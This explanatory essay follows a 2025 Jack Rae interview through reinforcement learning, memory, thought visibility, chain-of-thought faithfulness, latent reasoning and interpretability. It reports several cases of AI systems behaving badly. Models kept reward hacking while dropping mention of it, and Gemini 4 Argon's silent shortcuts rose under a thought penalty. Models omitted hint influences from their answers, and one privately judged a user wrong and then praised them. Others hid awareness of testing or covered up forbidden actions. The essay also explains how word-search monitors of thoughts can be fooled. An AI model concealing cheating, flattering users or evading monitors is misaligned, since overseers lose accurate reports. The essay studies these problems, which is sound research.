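The training logs showed why. Before reinforcement learning, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, which gave the training something to reward. When Qu first showed the models 100 worked examples of combined operations, all three improved under reinforcement learning. For one of the two that had been stuck, the success rate rose from 6.4% to 45.2% with one attempt per problem and from 18.0% to 48.2% with 64, so training enabled it to solve more problems and to solve them more reliably. Models that had learned only one of the operations, and saw no combined examples, stayed at zero.

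A little outside help can give models the same foothold on real mathematics. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average 256-attempt score of five models by 0.5 points. They then added a teacher model's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of each model's ability, and repeated the cycle three times. The scores ended 9.8 points above the base models'. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, so this isn't evidence for reinforcement learning on its own.

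The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that comes before it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to models that hadn't finished pretraining and raised their scores on both 1 and 32 attempts. According to Qu, the same study found that training on worked examples before reinforcement learning tended to produce only the sharpening that Yue and colleagues had seen. Google hasn't said what mixture of examples and reinforcement learning it used for Gemini, so it is hard to apply either result to those models.

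Rae's phrase about composing primitive skills has held up well. Reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has into new procedures, provided the model sometimes reaches a complete solution by chance. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities well beyond everything it learned in pretraining.

### Memory and agents

Labenz asked Rae what remained on the way to AGI, and whether longer context windows would solve memory. Rae, whose doctorate was on memory, said that windows of 1 million to 10 million tokens were starting to approach the scale of a lifetime, but "I still don't think memory is solved". He expected the answer to resemble the neural Turing machine and the differentiable neural computer, two earlier DeepMind designs. Unlike a context window, which keeps the text it receives, these networks learn what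 to write to a separate store and how to read from it later.

Rae already credited the combination of long context and thinking with making new problems solvable, and a better memory would add to it. He said thinking still had a long way to go before people could trust it on open-ended tasks. He also wanted agents that could use many tools and choose from a very wide range of actions.

Agents also matter to the dispute about new abilities. An agent that runs a program or searches for a document gets information it did not generate itself. Yue and colleagues suggested that the lack of such interaction might explain the limits they found. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites later work in which reinforcement learning took agents beyond what their base models could do.

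Rae also said, "The current systems to me feel like AGI." He was thinking of 2.5 Pro's ability to write a complex codebase in one go, which had seemed futuristic three years earlier. In the June talk, he said colleagues had used Gemini to rebuild DQN, DeepMind's early system for learning Atari games, from the original paper. Gemini wrote the algorithm, the training setup and an emulator for the games in minutes, rather than the months it would once have taken Rae's team.

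Yet in the same answer to Labenz, Rae said that better memory, deeper reasoning and more capable agents together "will really feel like AGI". He was describing an impression both times, and gave no test for when a system would qualify. He would not give a date either, answering only that it was hard to say and that AGI seemed to be "coming quite fast".

### Ramanujan and the mathematics of 2026

Rae ended the June talk with the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the early 20th-century Indian mathematician. As Rae told it, Ramanujan was cut off from other mathematicians and had a single textbook, but he invented an enormous amount of new mathematics by thinking about its problems for long enough. This simplifies the history, since Ramanujan read other books and later spent five years in Cambridge working with G. H. Hardy. Rae wanted models that could similarly start from little knowledge, think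 for millions of tokens, build up results along the way and eventually "push the frontier of human understanding".

A million tokens is about 16 times 2.5 Pro's maximum output, and several million would not fit in its context window. A model working at that length would have to store its results and retrieve them later, which is one reason the example depends on the memory system Rae wanted.

AI did extend the frontier of mathematics within eighteen months of the talk. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with the company's model Claude. He guided the approach until near the end, when Claude's work was far ahead of his. OpenAI's results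 needed less guidance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and posted solutions or progress on 372.

As Rae had hoped, the models in these results did mathematics nobody had done before. But they had learned from far more mathematics than any person could read, so the results don't show that a model can make discoveries from little prior knowledge. Rae's comparison with Ramanujan was as much about data efficiency as about discovery. Testing data efficiency would require pretraining a model on very little mathematics and leaving it to work out the rest.

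## Visible thoughts and whether they can be trusted

In April 2025 anyone using Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google's sites could read its thoughts exactly as the model had written them. Rae confirmed this to The Cognitive Revolution. Google had shown these raw thoughts with each release since December, in the Gemini app and in AI Studio, the website where developers try out its models. OpenAI showed users only summaries of its models' thoughts.

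Rae, who had no say in the decision, treated openness as a practical matter rather than a principle. He said that people liked seeing the raw text, and that some researchers valued it as a way to understand how a model reached its output. He added that the text could be long-winded and that a summary might be more useful. Google had tried laying thoughts out as a graph in its research tool NotebookLM, so that a reader could follow one idea at a time.

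Labenz said most people assumed that OpenAI hid its models' thoughts to stop rivals from training their own models on them, a technique called distillation. Rae replied that there could have been other reasons, including safety. If users can see the thoughts, the developer may feel it has to train the model to make them look nice, which could teach the model to write deceitful ones. On this view, hiding the raw thoughts removes the developer's reason to polish them.

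### The switch to summaries

Google switched to thought summaries at its I/O developer conference in May 2025, about six weeks after the interview came out. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini 2.5 Pro with a new Deep Think mode* described the summaries as a structured view of the model's reasoning and actions. Developers who had been reading the raw text in AI Studio considered the change a loss. On Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan called it "a fundamental downgrade" in the thread *Massive Regression*, in a post that received 107 likes.

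Most of the complaints were about debugging. Developers had used the thoughts to find where the model misread an instruction, so they could rewrite that part of the prompt. One developer cancelled a subscription, and another said DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can run with its thoughts visible, had become more useful than Gemini. Several had found the thoughts more candid than the answers. For example, the model might write in its thoughts that the user was clearly wrong and that it should stay polite, then answer with praise.

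Logan Kilpatrick, a senior product manager at Google DeepMind, replied in *Massive Regression* that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app, so summaries made it a better product. He called the change "purely cosmetic", since the model still reasoned with its full thoughts. He also pointed out that some months earlier Google had removed raw thoughts from its API, which other companies' software uses to call Gemini. For those companies, a summary was more than they'd had before. This qualifies Rae's account a little, because in April a person could read Gemini's thoughts on a web page, but a business could not record them automatically from its own product.

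Kilpatrick conceded that developers had good uses for the raw text and said Google could explore bringing it back to AI Studio. A product manager for the API admitted in *Massive Regression* that Google should have given more notice.

Neither of them mentioned distillation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of AI at Arizona State University, raised it in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, noting that rivals can use raw thoughts as training data. Google has not confirmed this motive, but it is plausible and would explain why Google cut off the API first, since that is the easiest place to collect thoughts in bulk.

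Google has not restored access to the raw thoughts. According to *Gemini thinking*, Google's current developer documentation, Gemini by default returns only its final output as readable text. Each thinking step also comes with a signature, an encrypted record of the model's reasoning. Developers can't read it, but their software can send it back on the next turn so that the model can continue from where it was. Developers can also request a summary, though it may be empty if the request was simple or the thought was an image. They can see how many tokens they are paying for, but they can't read the raw thoughts, which used 297 tokens in Google's sample reply, compared with 171 for the answer.

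### Whether to train on the thoughts

While Google still showed the raw thoughts, their oddities mattered for the product as well as for research. Gemini tended to think in English even when solving reasoning problems in other languages. It did well on these problems, and the team debated whether thinking in English helped or was just a bad experience for users. Besides following a template, the thoughts sometimes repeated themselves or included text with no obvious use.

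Rae described one philosophy as letting the model do whatever makes its answers better, since the thoughts are supposed to be "a scratch space". This is a reasonable way to get good answers, but it makes the thoughts harder to interpret. If text that looks useless can still help the model, readers can't tell from the text alone which parts mattered.

A developer could fix such oddities by rewarding tidy thoughts or penalizing bad ones, and Labenz asked whether that should be taboo. OpenAI had reported in March 2025 that when it penalized a model for writing about cheating, the model eventually went back to cheating but didn't write about it. Rae first answered that Google was learning from how people used the experimental models. When Labenz asked again, Rae said that any thoughts Google displays should be "interpretable and faithful to the computation that the model is taking", and that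 "we probably don't want to add training objectives which would encourage things like deceit".

That falls short of a ban, and it leaves open the difficult case, in which a developer encourages deceit without intending to. OpenAI meant its penalty to stop cheating, and the concealment was a side effect.

Google later came across the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking had also reached the model's written thoughts. Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected results.

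According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its thoughts rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

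The 61% measures vocabulary, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell by much less. If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the telltale features, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. The silent ones would go from about 11 to 46, and the ones the model wrote about from about 89 to 80. Anyone who monitored this run by searching the thoughts for suspicious words would have seen a big improvement while the cheating got worse.

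In a comparable run, Google removed "thought visibility", which presumably means that the scoring process could no longer see the thoughts. The model then mentioned hacking about as often at the end of the run as at the beginning, which makes it fairly likely that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and Google did not use it for any production model, but Google gave it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its thoughts. That position is much closer to the rule Labenz had proposed than the one Rae was willing to take eighteen months earlier.

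### Do the thoughts show what produced the answer?

Training that does not directly reward or penalize the thoughts removes one incentive for a model to hide things in them. It does not make the thoughts faithful to the computation that produced the answer, because a model can receive an outcome reward whether its thoughts are accurate, irrelevant or wrong.

Kambhampati pressed this point in VentureBeat. He and his co-authors cite experiments in which models trained on false reasoning with correct answers learned to solve problems about as well as models trained on carefully prepared reasoning. If false steps can work that well, sensible-looking steps are weak evidence of how a model got its answer. He thought summaries would be easier for most people to follow, but had the same doubt about them. Similarly, a teacher who solves a problem after many false starts may leave them out of the explanation.

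Researchers can test one part of faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) did this with 12 open-weight thinking models, whose raw thoughts anyone can read. The researchers added misleading hints to the models' questions and collected 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer. They then checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its thoughts and in its answer.

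| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Thoughts only | 55.4% |
| Thoughts and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

(The figure for "thoughts and answer" is what remains after subtracting the other three.)

Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of these cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the thoughts. The developers on Google's forum had also found the thoughts more candid than the answers, and the experiment suggests that they did lose information. How much they lost depends on whether Google's summaries keep such admissions, which the experiment did not test. The results also varied a lot by model and hint. For some combinations, only the thoughts revealed the hint in more than 90% of cases.

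The 88% probably overstates faithfulness in general, because a model can mention a hint, which is a single known influence, while leaving out much else that affected the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined mistakes that nobody had planted, in which a model took a plainly illogical step without acknowledging it. To test whether the models could recognize these steps as illogical, the researchers had each model grade its own solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, flagged a step in all 13 of its faulty solutions, and DeepSeek R1 did so in both of its own.

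The researchers took this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Claude also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions. A model that flags so many solutions would catch most real errors even if it could barely tell faulty solutions from sound ones. R1 was more selective, flagging 34 of its other 170, but two faulty solutions are very little evidence.

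Newer models may be harder to monitor through their thoughts because they can do more of their reasoning internally. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found the thoughts of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

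Google's models have a related weakness. According to Cheng, they are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their thoughts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher on this than any current model. Researchers developed the benchmark only after Google had released that model. A monitor that relies on a model's thoughts is safer when the model can't easily change them, though a model that can control its thoughts isn't necessarily hiding anything in them.

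### Reasoning without text

Labenz also asked Rae about latent reasoning, in which a model would leave no written thoughts to read. Each pass through an ordinary thinking model's layers ends in a vector, a long list of numbers that the model uses to choose the next token. Meta's researchers had tried skipping the token and feeding the vector straight back in, so the model could run for many passes without writing anything.

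Reasoning in vectors instead of words has advantages. A vector can hold more information than a single word, and Labenz said that Meta's model had needed fewer passes to reach similar performance. There was also some evidence that the model could keep several possible solutions open at once, whereas written reasoning tends to follow one at a time. Labenz still found the approach "quite scary" because he wanted to know what his AI was thinking.

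Rae opposed making a technology taboo before anyone had studied it, unless the arguments for doing so were incredibly strong. If latent reasoning improved the models' thinking and researchers could make it interpretable and safe, he saw no reason not to explore it.

Rae cited MuZero, a DeepMind system for playing games, as a precedent for a system that reasons in vectors but can still be inspected. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, chose a move by playing out possible continuations and working out the actual board position after each one. MuZero searched through vectors instead. Rae said this made it the most powerful system in the series, and that its vectors "could still be decoded into states", meaning positions in the game.

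Labenz objected that a game has a definite state to decode to. If a decoder reads a chess position out of a vector, a researcher can compare it with the real board and count the errors. There is nothing comparable to check against when a general model is weighing up a contract or deciding whether to follow an instruction, so a fluent but mistaken translation could go unnoticed. MuZero was also an easier case than Rae's summary suggests, or at least a different one. DeepMind trained its vectors to predict good moves, rewards and the eventual result without requiring them to reproduce the board, so decoding was a separate problem even there.

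Rae did not really answer the objection, but he made the good point that researchers need tools to check how closely a model's thoughts match its underlying computation. They need these tools whether the thoughts are vectors or words, even though thoughts in words seem to match the computation before anyone has checked.

Anthropic has since found a partial substitute for the missing board. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model they wanted to study to describe an internal vector in ordinary language, and a second copy to rebuild the vector from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the reward for both.

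This makes it possible to train a decoder when nobody knows the right translation. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy should rebuild the vector less accurately. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, and two copies trained together could in principle settle on wording that lets them rebuild the vector but misleads people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, which a person reading only the written thoughts would have missed.

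Google's models may already do some of their thinking outside text. Google mentions that one kind of thought content, "image latents" (internal representations of images), may have no text summary. It does not say that Gemini reasons in vectors more generally.

### Has interpretability kept pace?

Whether latent reasoning can be safe depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Labenz doubted that the field would be ready in time. He had spent hours with Anthropic's latest work and admired it, but its simplified models accounted for only about half the behaviour of the larger model they were used to explain.

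Rae was more hopeful. He didn't expect capability to grow exponentially while interpretability grew only linearly. "I would imagine the two are going to track each other," he said, arguing that stronger models would also be better tools for studying models.

The mechanism he described is real. Anthropic's translation tool consists of two language models, and it can put its findings into sentences because language models are good at writing them. But the field as a whole has lowered its ambitions since Rae spoke. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress by experiment.

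Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey wrote that the team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favored work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The change was partly due to urgency, because Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why.

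Rae's prediction can't be tested exactly, because capability and interpretability have no common scale. If it meant that researchers would still understand models about as well as before while the models improved, it looks wrong so far, because a complete account of how models work has proved difficult and models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The prediction looks more accurate for narrower tools. Anthropic already uses translations of internal activity in the monitors for its products, though Lindsey's team does not consider the translations reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
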